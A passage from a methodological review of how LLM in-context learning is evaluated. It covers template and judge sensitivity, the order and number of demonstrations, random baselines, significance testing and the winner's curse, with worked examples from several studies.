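The highest correlations in the table also depend on which models the researchers ranked. On ARC-Challenge the commercial models averaged 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%, so changing the template can reorder the open models while the commercial ones stay on top. Each swap also lowers the correlation less when there are more models. If two neighbours change places, Spearman's rho is 0.8 with four models and 0.96 with seven. With the judge scoring GPQA answers, the correlation was 0.90 for all seven models but only 0.50 for the four open ones. Among four models,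 rho is 0.6 when two separate pairs of neighbours swap places and 0.4 when one model passes two others. Researchers who compare selection methods are usually ranking close competitors, so the four-model figure is more relevant to them.

The human check fits less well with the claim that sensitivity is mainly an artefact of scoring. On GPQA, people gave Gemma-2's answers the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. For the other 48%, rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was right, even with no scoring rule involved. Gemma-2 may have been guessing on many of these graduate-level questions, and guesses change easily. Its average accuracy can still stay about the same if a rewording corrects about as many answers as it spoils. These changes on individual questions agree with Sadrieh's finding that the effect of a wording differs from example to example.

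Hua and colleagues' evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a poor scorer can create large swings in average accuracy, which a better scorer removes. Individual answers still depend on the prompt.

The researchers also did not compare methods of choosing demonstrations. Only MATH used demonstrations, and they changed those along with the template. The ranking of the models hardly changed, although GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts changed on 32% of the questions that people checked. Voronov and colleagues measured template effects using label probabilities, mostly in base models, and nobody has rerun those experiments with a judge to see how much of the effect would remain.

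### How steady the judges are

An LLM judge also needs a prompt, and Hua and colleagues kept theirs nearly constant. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by at most a point. They also compared the judge with the majority verdict of three human markers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.98 or higher on the multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the human markers agreed with each other no better.

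Other judges fail outright. Jo and colleagues had several models mark answers to TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Qwen3-32B's answers scored 49.5% when Qwen3-14B judged them, 3.1% when Qwen3-32B judged them itself, and 93.9% when R1-Llama-8B did. Human markers checked 100 verdicts and confirmed that Qwen3-32B tended to reject correct answers, while R1-Llama-8B leaned towards marking answers correct.

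*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much rewording a prompt changes the verdicts of 25 judges. Because a judge may contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same, each judge saw the same item twice under wording A and twice under wording B. The effect of rewording was the difference between a judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings and its agreement on a repeated prompt. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points on yes/no questions about factual accuracy, and by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

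Reducing the randomness of a judge's output does not solve this. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of over a million judgments, doing so made a Qwen judge more consistent between calls, but the estimated effect of wording on its verdicts rose nearly fivefold.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a judge's prompt changes the ranking of the models under test. They wrote five versions of each judge prompt, which human raters largely considered equivalent. Judges that saw the same prompt five times agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa fell to 0.40. People who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

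For the ranking test, the researchers used one judge to score four models, including GPT-4o and a Qwen model, on 100 examples per task under each wording. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, the judge rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 against a reference. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.18. Four models form six pairs, so on average about two and a half pairs changed order between two wordings, compared with three if the rankings were unrelated. GPT-4o ranked from first to third depending on the wording, and the Qwen model from first to fourth.

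That result does not necessarily contradict Hua and colleagues, because the two experiments changed different prompts. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions to the models under test and asked the judge for a match or no match. Subasic and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions and asked for a rating on a five-point scale, the kind of output that was least stable in *JudgeSense*. A yes/no judge with a reference answer is probably steadier, but nobody has run the SQuAD test that way.

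The size of the gaps between models also matters. On ratings of general response quality, the wordings agreed poorly about individual answers (kappa 0.28), yet on one of the dialogue datasets all five ranked the four models in the same order. On correctness, the wordings agreed better about individual answers (0.47) but ranked the models inconsistently. This would make sense if the models were far apart in dialogue quality and nearly level on SQuAD, where a few changed ratings among 100 answers could reorder them. So the tau of 0.18 should not be read as a general error rate for judges.

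Changing the judge model can also change a ranking, especially when there is no reference answer and the judge only picks the better of two replies. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of five judges, Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, with a median of 0.667. Random errors at each judge's observed rate could account for all of these values, so the values don't prove that any judge favoured particular systems. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a tau of 0.42 to 0.87 between four judges' rankings on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval.

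### Comparing papers that scored answers differently

The same scoring rule can favour one method over another. Demonstrations teach a model what form its answer should take as well as how to do the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds the right answer to 70% of the questions under both method A and method B, but puts 95% of its answers in the expected form with A's demonstrations and only 80% with B's. If form and correctness are independent, strict text matching scores A at 66.5% and B at 56%, while a good judge scores both at 70%. The 10.5-point lead matters to someone whose software must read the output automatically, but it is misleading as evidence that A helps the model solve more problems.

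If one paper scores method A by text matching and another scores method B with a judge, the gap between their scores reflects both the scorers and the methods. Each paper's own comparison with random demonstrations is more useful, provided that the scorer extracted answers equally well from replies produced with the method and with random demonstrations. Papers can show this by reporting how many replies yielded no answer in each condition.

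If papers published the models' replies, other researchers could settle many such cases with little computation. Rerunning an extraction rule on stored text needs no model calls, and rescoring with a judge model takes one call per reply. Papers that compare option probabilities have no replies to store, so researchers would have to run the models again.

A paper that uses a model as a judge should report which model it used and the exact prompt, and the ranking of the methods should hold under several wordings of that prompt. Subasic and colleagues also tried combining the scores from five wordings. On one dataset, using the score that more than half of the wordings gave raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the average score. But outside the yes/no tasks, about 41% of the items had no majority score, and if those items are dropped, part of the gain comes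 from leaving out the hardest cases.

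## Which examples are drawn, in what order and how many

Two researchers who agree on the template and the scoring rule can still put different demonstrations in the prompt. Choosing four demonstrations from a pool of 100 gives 94,109,400 possible prompts, counting each of the 3,921,225 sets in all 24 orders. A paper samples a handful of them. Liu and colleagues drew five, and the standard deviation of the scores was about two-thirds of the gain they reported for TopK.

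### The order of the demonstrations

In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that some of the 24 possible orders of four SST-2 reviews gave over 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, the same as guessing. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the second largest. Zhao and colleagues found the same instability that year. Changing only the order of the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on sentiment classification from 54% to 93%, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers propose bias fix for GPT-3 and other language models*.

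Zhao and colleagues blamed biases that have little to do with the question. The model favours labels that appear often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in its training text. If the last two demonstrations are negative reviews, the next answer is more likely to be "negative". Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measured the effect of position by moving examples through all four places in a prompt for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. An example's effect on accuracy grew steadily with its position, and was about two points larger in the last place than in the first.

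These biases probably explain only part of the problem. When Lu and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' calibration, accuracy rose but still varied widely with the order of the examples. They also compared the six ways of arranging two positive and two negative labels, and none did well across models. If models simply favoured the last label, the same arrangements would do well or badly in every model, unless each model also favoured one label regardless of order.

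Larger models were less sensitive to the order of examples, but not on every task. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2 across orders and 94.7% with the best orders. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it averaged 71.2% across orders and 81.1% with the best orders.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones, using 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and scored the prompts on the same 500 test questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points across orders of the same set and 2.25 points across sets ordered by the same rule. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than selection (2.34 against 1.98).

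The two figures overlap because a fixed ordering rule applied to new examples puts new content in every position, so some of what the study counts as the effect of selection is a chance effect of order. Two points is far less than the swings reported in 2021, but those were gaps between the best and worst orders, and Li and colleagues used at least eight demonstrations per prompt. With three demonstrations, *OptiSeq* (2025) found that accuracy varied across the possible orders by about 17 points in text classification and about 12 points when models had to write sequences of software calls.

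Liu and colleagues concluded that the order of examples hardly mattered once they had retrieved similar ones, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call its effect on their predictions negligible in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*. A researcher can't assume that order will or won't matter for a new model and dataset. A good order for one dataset also can't simply be reused on another. When Li and colleagues took the best ordering for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and applied it to the harder MATH problems, it averaged 14.5%, against 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for the best order found on MATH itself.

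### The number of demonstrations

Several papers advise using four or eight demonstrations because accuracy levels off there. Schoch and Ji (2025) tested this advice in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* while also varying which examples were in the prompt and their order.

They drew 20 examples at random, shuffled them, and added them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each addition. They repeated this for 20 shuffles of the same examples, then drew a new set of 20, for five sets in all. That makes 100 sequences for each pairing of the eight models and eight datasets. If they had drawn fresh examples for every shot count, a change in accuracy between four and five demonstrations could have come from the different examples rather than the larger number of them.

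Averaged over the sequences, most of the improvement in accuracy came within the first eight demonstrations, as the advice predicts, and the curves then flattened. But accuracy for individual sequences kept jumping up and down as far as 20 demonstrations, and the best shot count could fall anywhere in the range. The average curve shows expected accuracy over many prompts, but a user has one prompt, and four or eight demonstrations may be a poor choice for it.

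In Schoch and Ji's runs, a single demonstration could raise accuracy well above the zero-shot score or lower it well below, depending on the example drawn. This held across nearly all models and datasets, although earlier work had suggested that one demonstration helps even with a random label. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and are now old. The study doesn't cover prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

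Schoch and Ji then tried to turn their measurements into a selection method. They scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts it had appeared in, across orders and shot counts. They then compared the six highest-scoring and the six lowest-scoring examples with randomly chosen examples, using Llama 2 13B on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The high-scoring examples gave stable results above zero-shot accuracy. With more than one demonstration, however, random examples did better on average, but their results varied far more. Both the scoring and the final test used QNLI's validation data, which should if anything have favoured the chosen examples.

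That result comes from one model and one dataset, and Nguyen and Wong had more success with a similar idea. They scored each example by the average accuracy of prompts that contained it minus that of prompts that did not. Over seven models and nine tasks, the examples they chose had an average rank of 2.96 among seven methods, against 4.37 for random examples. They packed as many demonstrations into the prompt as would fit, up to 52 on some tasks. The method's advantage was clearest from about eight demonstrations upwards, and with very few it sometimes did worse than other methods. Schoch and Ji used six, which is in the weaker range, so the two results may not conflict.

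### What "random baseline" means

The random baseline is supposed to make selection papers comparable, but researchers compute it in different ways. Suppose an experimenter draws five sets of demonstrations at random and scores each set on the test set and on validation data, which are labelled examples kept apart for making choices.

| Accuracy (%), invented | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
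|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 71 | 70 | 76 | 82 | 78 |
| Test | 69 | 73 | 74 | 79 | 80 |

A new selection method scores 78% on the test set. Its lead depends on what the paper calls random:

| Meaning of "random" | Baseline (%) | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed draw for the whole test | 69 to 80 | +9 to −2 |
| Mean of the five draws | 75 | +3 |
| A fresh draw for each question | about 75 | about +3 |
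| Best of the five on validation data | 79 | −1 |

Drawing new examples for each question gives the same expected score as the mean over draws, because each question is as likely to get a good set as a bad one. The score also varies less than with one fixed draw, since luck with the examples averages out over the questions. The best of five draws on validation data is harder to beat. Here that is draw 4, which scores 79% on the test.

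The mean is the right baseline for testing whether a method beats an arbitrary choice. But a method that needs labelled data to choose its demonstrations should also beat the simplest use of that data, which is to try some random sets and keep the best. Nguyen and Wong report both baselines. Their method leads plain random choice by 1.41 places in average rank, but it leads the best random set, which has an average rank of 3.62, by only 0.66. *Process In-Context Learning* (2026) also lists random choice and the best choice on validation data as separate baselines.

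The selection has to happen on validation data, because picking the best draw by its test score rewards luck. If draws vary by the 2.25 points that Li and colleagues measured, the best of ten would average about 3.5 points above the mean, assuming independent and normally distributed scores. That is as large as many published gains. Li and colleagues measured the difference for orders, trying 128 and choosing the winner either on 1,000 validation questions or on the test itself:

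| Accuracy (%) | Average order | Best on validation | Best on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 65.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 58.9 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 68.3 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DBPedia | 32.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |

For Llama on GSM8K, only 1.1 points of the 3.8-point gain remain when the order is chosen on validation data. On DBPedia nearly all of the gain remains, because the average order did so badly that a search easily found a better one. Li and colleagues stress that the order they chose on validation data recovers over 95% of the best possible accuracy on generation tasks, but for Llama on GSM8K a random order already recovered 94.5%. The search also takes many model calls.

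Papers also differ in whether they balance the labels. *Meta-Sel* (2026) draws its random demonstrations uniformly from the pool, whereas Nguyen and Wong take roughly equal numbers from each label so that an uneven mix doesn't bias the answers. Balanced sampling is probably the stronger baseline.

A selection method can do worse than random selection, so *Meta-Sel* is misleading when it calls random selection a "lower-bound reference". In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on sentiment in lines of poetry, random demonstrations scored 55.3%, while TopK scored 26.3% and BM25, which matches shared words, scored 26.5%.

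### A selection method from 2026

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiSP, which draws a random set of demonstrations for each question, with one example per label. A small trained model then predicts whether the main model will answer correctly with that set. DiSP uses the first set that passes. It makes at most 10, 20 or 30 draws, depending on how hard the question looks, and uses a random set if none passes.

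Wang and colleagues' random baseline uses one random set of examples per question. The DiSP scores are means of six runs, but the paper doesn't state whether the baseline was repeated. Wang and colleagues also ran 1,000 random draws for every test question and reported the success rate for each of four difficulty groups. Weighting those rates by group size gives an average accuracy over the five datasets of 73.3% for Llama 3 8B and 78.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The baseline scores are 73.3% and 77.8%, so the baseline is a fair estimate of the average accuracy of random choice. The two can differ by more on single datasets, up to 2.2 points for Llama on SST-5.

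DiSP averaged 77.6% on Llama and 82.9% on Qwen, 4.3 and 5.1 points above random choice. Two of the three older trained methods in the comparison averaged below random choice on Llama. DiSP uses validation data to set its acceptance thresholds, but the table does not include the simpler method of drawing random sets and keeping the one that scores best on validation data. It therefore does not show how much of DiSP's lead that method would have matched.

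DiSP's predictor has no access to the right answers to test questions, and this restriction is essential. In the hardest group of TREC questions, Llama answered correctly with only 3.2% of random draws. At that success rate, the chance that at least one of 30 draws works is 1 − 0.968³⁰, or 62%. Checking the answers and keeping a draw that worked would therefore make success likely on a nearly hopeless question, without any real improvement.

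### Each method at its own best shot count

Zhang and colleagues use gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the prompt's embedding, to estimate which demonstrations help. This avoids running the model on every candidate prompt. Their main comparison uses DeepSeek-7B on six datasets with three random seeds. For each baseline, they varied the number of demonstrations, k, from 3 to 8 and reported the best test F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses). There is no mention of a validation set for choosing k in the caption or the description of the set-up, so they appear to have chosen it by test score.

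Reporting each method's best score across six shot counts inflates results in the same way as reporting the best of N draws. If a method's six scores differed only by chance, the highest would average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean. A method with a standard deviation of 3 points would gain 3.8 points this way, and one with a standard deviation of 1 point would gain 1.3. The actual gain is smaller, because scores at neighbouring shot counts share test questions and often demonstrations. The method whose scores vary most still gains the most, and this is often the random baseline, so the practice can also put a new method at a disadvantage.

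Zhang and colleagues' random-ensemble version beat the strongest baseline by 21.3 points on the poetry dataset and by 12.6 on modular addition (sums that wrap round at a fixed number). Choosing k afterwards cannot plausibly explain gaps that large, but it could explain the leads of 1.1 to 2.1 points on the other four datasets.

Reporting each method at its own best k also makes papers harder to compare, because another paper may fix k at 4 for the same baseline. Researchers can avoid both problems by using validation data to choose each method's k from the same list of values, or by reporting the score at every k. Schoch and Ji's single sequences gave erratic results, so the choice should also be based on several draws, because the best k for one draw may be the worst for the next.

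## Small test sets, many candidates and few datasets

A method that leads by three percentage points on a test of 200 questions has answered six more questions correctly. Luck can easily explain a difference of six questions, especially when a researcher has tried many configurations and kept the one with the highest score. Even a lead too large to be luck may depend on the datasets tested and may not hold on others.

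### The error in a single score

Suppose a method can answer 75% of all questions of some kind, and an experimenter tests it on 200 of them, drawn at random. Another draw would contain more easy questions or fewer, so the score varies from sample to sample. The typical size of this variation is the standard error. For a share p of right answers among n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true accuracy of p = 0.75 and n = 200 questions, the standard error is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, here between 69% and 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

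The formula assumes that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated a standard error on DROP of 1.34 points with this grouping taken into account and 0.44 without, so the simple formula made the score look about three times as precise as it was.

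If two papers test two methods on separate samples, the sampling error in each score affects the difference between the scores. At 75% accuracy on 200 questions, each score has a standard error of 3.06 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(3.06² + 3.06²), or 4.3 points. The difference must exceed 8.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than 5% of comparisons between equally good methods.

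This problem is older than prompting. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) compared the gains in published language-processing papers with the smallest gain each test set could reliably detect. On SST-2, the average published gain was well below that minimum, and most of the papers had no significance test.

### Both methods on the same questions

Within one paper, both methods usually answer the same questions. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores rise, and most of that effect cancels in the difference between them. The difference depends on the questions that exactly one method gets right.

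McNemar's test uses only those questions. Let b be the number that only method A answers correctly and c the number that only method B does. If the methods are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to fall to A as to B, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In these invented examples A always answers 150 of 200 questions and B 140, a lead of five points:

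| How far the answers agree | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 12 | 2 | 1.8 points | 0.01 |
| Loosely | 35 | 25 | 3.9 points | 0.25 |
| No more than chance | 45 | 35 | 4.5 points | 0.31 |

The same lead is significant in the first row but not in the others. Readers given only the two accuracies cannot tell which row applies, so papers should publish b and c or, better, the result on every question. The last row has the same standard error as a test on separate samples, because pairing reduces the standard error only when the methods tend to succeed on the same questions.

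*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, uses the exact version of the test to compare three prompts, each given to every model on the same documents. The smallest detectable difference was about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents and between 1.2 and 2.4 points with 1,001.

When a paper gives only accuracies, the standard error of one score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the two are usually about the same. At 75% accuracy on 200 questions, a lead must therefore be about 6 points to be significant. Two prompts for the same model may agree more closely than two different models do, which would lower the threshold.

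On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy needs a lead of about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. Part of the remaining noise comes from the model, which can give different answers to the same question on different runs. According to Wang, combining a paired test with averaging over many answers per question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

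A threshold of 6 points does not mean that the test will find a true advantage of 6 points, because chance pushes the measured lead below the threshold about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect an advantage δ with 80% probability:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

If the difference between the methods on a single question has variance ω² = 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point advantage takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, a test of 200 questions can reliably detect only an advantage of 6.6 points or more, which is larger than most gains reported in papers on example selection.

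### Ten configurations on six datasets

An October 2026 study by Krazius and colleagues shows that such a test can settle little. They compared zero-shot prompting with nine configurations that used 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples as a fixed list of demonstrations, as a pool for retrieval or as material for optimising the instruction. GPT-4o-mini answered 200 questions from each of six datasets, and the ten averages ranged from 74.0% to 78.3%.

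The researchers used McNemar's test to compare the best configuration with the runner-up on five of the six datasets. They skipped the sixth, where three configurations tied for first place. They ran eight tests because some datasets had joint runners-up.

None of the eight tests showed a significant difference, but none was likely to. In six of them the winner led by half a point, which is one question out of 200, and with a one-question lead McNemar's p-value is always 1. The other two, on a navigation task, compared sizes of the same technique, a fixed list of 300 demonstrations against lists of 100 and 200. In both, the lead was four questions and the p-value was 0.219, so the winner alone was right on five questions and the runner-up alone on one.

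The study did not test whether the best configuration's lead over zero-shot prompting was statistically significant. On the arithmetic questions, retrieval from 300 examples answered 23 more questions correctly than zero-shot prompting, a lead of 11.5 points. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the two sets of answers agreed no more than chance, and a lower one if they agreed more. The results are public, so anyone could run this test without calling the model again. The study therefore shows that the leading configurations are too close to separate, not that prompting technique makes no difference.

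They also ran each configuration only once and kept the list of demonstrations fixed, so the scores include the full effect of which demonstrations happened to be drawn.

Krazius and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests. If a researcher runs ten independent tests on equally good methods, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. The correction didn't change their conclusion, but it can change whether a result is significant. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a Gemini model was right and a Grok model wrong on 17 of 546 test cases, and the reverse was true on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of four p-values, so Holm's procedure multiplied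 it by three, giving 0.104, which is not significant.

### The winner's advantage

A correction for multiple tests guards against false claims of a difference, but the winner's score is still too high on average. Suppose that ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 75% and that their scores are independent, each with a standard error of 3.1 points. As with the best of ten random draws in the previous section, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the winner scores 79.7% on average, 4.7 points above its true accuracy. The average excess is 1.03 standard errors with four candidates and 1.87 with twenty.

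Configurations tested on the same questions have correlated errors, because an easy sample raises all ten scores together without favoring any candidate. If the errors have a correlation of r, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − r), which reduces it to 3.3 points when r is 0.5 and 2.1 points when r is 0.8.

Krazius and colleagues' ten configurations scored between 74.5% and 79.0% on Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. If ten configurations were equally good and their errors were independent, the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 9 points. Testing them on the same questions would narrow that gap. Instruction optimisation scored highest, but ten equally good configurations could have produced similar results by chance.

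If some candidates really are better than others, the winner owes less to luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. Let e be the standard error that is specific to each candidate, s the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, and κ the multiplier for the number of candidates. Their formula for the expected overstatement simplifies to

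overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

When s is 0, this equals κ × e, the 4.7 points above. For the same ten candidates, it falls to 2.1 points when the true differences are twice as large as the errors.

Prompt optimisation repeats this selection many times, often on very few questions. At 75% accuracy, a score on 16 questions has a standard error of 11 points. Hu and Tang tested the instruction optimiser GEPA. It chose its instruction by the score on 16 validation questions, and the researchers then scored the original and the chosen instruction on 600 others:

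| Dataset | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (bank customers' queries) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. This finding matters to anyone who measures progress by an optimiser's own validation score. It does not cast doubt on the gains published in the GEPA paper, which reported accuracy on separate test sets.

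The remedy is again to score the winner on enough fresh questions. When Hu and Tang checked their own instruction-rewriting loops on 64 fresh questions, the average overstatement disappeared, but a single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points, as large as many of the gains.

Public leaderboards have the same bias. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 leaderboards. They resampled each leaderboard's tasks, measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set, and scaled that gap to the full number of tasks. The estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest values came from leaderboards with only 50 tasks. To check the estimates, they picked winners on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Correcting for the estimated bias reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38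 to 0.73 points.

### Whether the same prompt wins again

The winner's score falls on new questions, and a different candidate may win. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU. They tested them without demonstrations on three small open models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. At each subset size (50, 100 or 200 questions), they drew five subsets with different random seeds and ran all 20 prompts on each. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the seeds changed only the questions.

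These are the results for subsets of 200. Five subsets form ten pairs, and the table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings in a pair and the share of pairs in which the same prompt came first:

| Model | Correlation, GSM8K | Correlation, MMLU | Same winner, GSM8K | Same winner, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 20% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.82 | 20% | 30% |
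| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 30% | 10% |

On GSM8K, the prompt rankings for Phi-3-mini from different subsets had a correlation of 0.91, but two subsets agreed on the best prompt only one time in five. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the five subsets produced five different winners. Every subset ranked the clearly bad prompts near the bottom, which kept the correlation high, but a few questions decided the order of the good ones.

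Du and colleagues write that MMLU rankings are steadier than GSM8K rankings because errors build up in multi-step arithmetic. Their figures show steadier MMLU rankings only for Qwen2.5-7B. For the other two models, the GSM8K rankings had the higher correlation at all three subset sizes, so the explanation can't be right in general.

They also proposed a rule for choosing a prompt more safely. The usual rule takes the prompt with the highest average over several subsets. Theirs takes the highest lower confidence bound, which is

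average − z × σ / √K

where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores, K is the number of subsets and z sets the strength of the penalty. They used z = 1. Suppose that over four subsets one prompt averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another averages 69% with 2 points. Their bounds are 66% and 68%, so the rule picks the second prompt.

To test the rule, the researchers chose a prompt on four subsets and scored it on the fifth, for each model, dataset and subset size. The rule did better than the plain average in six of the 18 cases, worse in four and the same in eight. It gained 0.4 points on average, but that gain falls to about zero without one case. In that case, Qwen2.5-7B on subsets of 50 GSM8K questions, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. Du and colleagues say that on GSM8K the rule always matches or improves on the plain average, but it did worse in two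 of the nine GSM8K cases.

One reason for the weak results may be that σ includes differences in difficulty between subsets. A hard subset lowers every prompt's score, and the rule counts this as instability even though it does not affect which prompt is better. Measuring each prompt against the average of all 20 on the same subset would fix this, but the paper did not try it. Four scores also give only a rough estimate of σ.

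A small sample is still useful for discarding bad prompts. An experimenter can drop the clearly worse ones after 50 or 100 questions and use the rest of the budget to test the few that remain.

### Adding up the sources of error

The error discussed so far in this section comes only from the sample of questions. A comparison between two methods also depends on the templates and demonstration draws, as earlier sections showed, and on the datasets.

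Let Δ be the true average advantage of method A over method B across all the tasks a reader cares about. On any one dataset the advantage differs from Δ by some amount, and each template, draw and question adds a further deviation. A study's estimate is Δ plus the averages of the deviations it happened to sample. If the deviations are independent, their variances add up, and the average of m deviations with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/m. For a study with D datasets and, on each of them, T templates, R draws of demonstrations and Q questions, this gives

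Var(estimate) = σ_D²/D + σ_T²/(D × T) + σ_R²/(D × R) + σ_Q²/(D × Q)

Each variance is divided by the number of different datasets, templates, draws or questions in the whole study. All four are variances of the difference between the methods' scores, so a template that lowers both scores by ten points adds nothing to them. If the researcher uses the same T templates on every dataset, and each template favours the same method every time, the second denominator is only T. The formula also leaves out combined effects, such as a template that helps A only on certain questions.

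The dataset term does not depend on the number of questions, Q, or on T or R. Suppose that the true advantage varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that a study uses five datasets. The standard error is then at least 4/√5, or 1.8 points, however many questions the researcher adds. Because the researcher has to estimate the spread from only five datasets, the 95% interval uses the t-distribution's multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which makes it about ±5 points. Such a study can't establish an average advantage of 3 points.

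A spread of 4 points is realistic. In Krazius and colleagues' table, retrieval from 300 examples differs from zero-shot prompting by +11.5, +7.5, −0.5, −2.5, +1.0 and +6.0 points on the six datasets. The average is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 5.4. Question noise accounts for part of that spread, and subtracting it with Wang's rule of thumb leaves about 4.5 points. If only those six datasets matter, the 95% interval for the average advantage is about 1.5 to 6.2 points, and retrieval is ahead. If they represent reasoning tasks in general, the interval is −1.8 to +9.5, which includes zero. Neither interval accounts for this configuration having the best average of the ten configurations.

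Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers without task-specific training, with a small model trained separately on each of ten emotion datasets. Averaged over the ten, Jev was 0.9 points behind, with an interval of −4.5 to +1.0. But the true difference varied between datasets with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Jev was 13 points ahead on one and 18 points behind on another. The interval was wider for the average over datasets of this kind, from −7.4 to +5.2, and wider still for a single new dataset, from −22 to +20.

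Adding datasets would narrow the interval for the average but not the interval for a single new dataset, because that interval reflects real differences between tasks. Someone with one task in mind should therefore test the methods on that task instead of relying on a published average.

The same arithmetic applies to LLM judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 ratings and found that some of the variance came from judges favouring particular systems. Adding questions does not reduce this variance if the study has only one judge. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference one judge could detect was 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median published improvement that Anand collected was 0.28 points. The limit nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two replies instead of rating each one, so changing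 the procedure can sometimes remove this kind of variance even when adding questions does not.

### Spending the same number of calls differently

The formula shows how best to use a fixed budget. The next table assumes that the standard deviation of one method's advantage over another is 4 points between datasets, 4 between templates and 3 between draws. It takes the question term from Wang's rule of thumb at 75% accuracy. The experimenter runs each method once on each test question, with one template and one set of demonstrations, so the rows with ten templates divide the questions among the templates. All the inputs are illustrative.

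| Datasets | Questions per dataset | Templates and draws per dataset | Calls per method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 | ±8.8 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.9 | ±8.0 |
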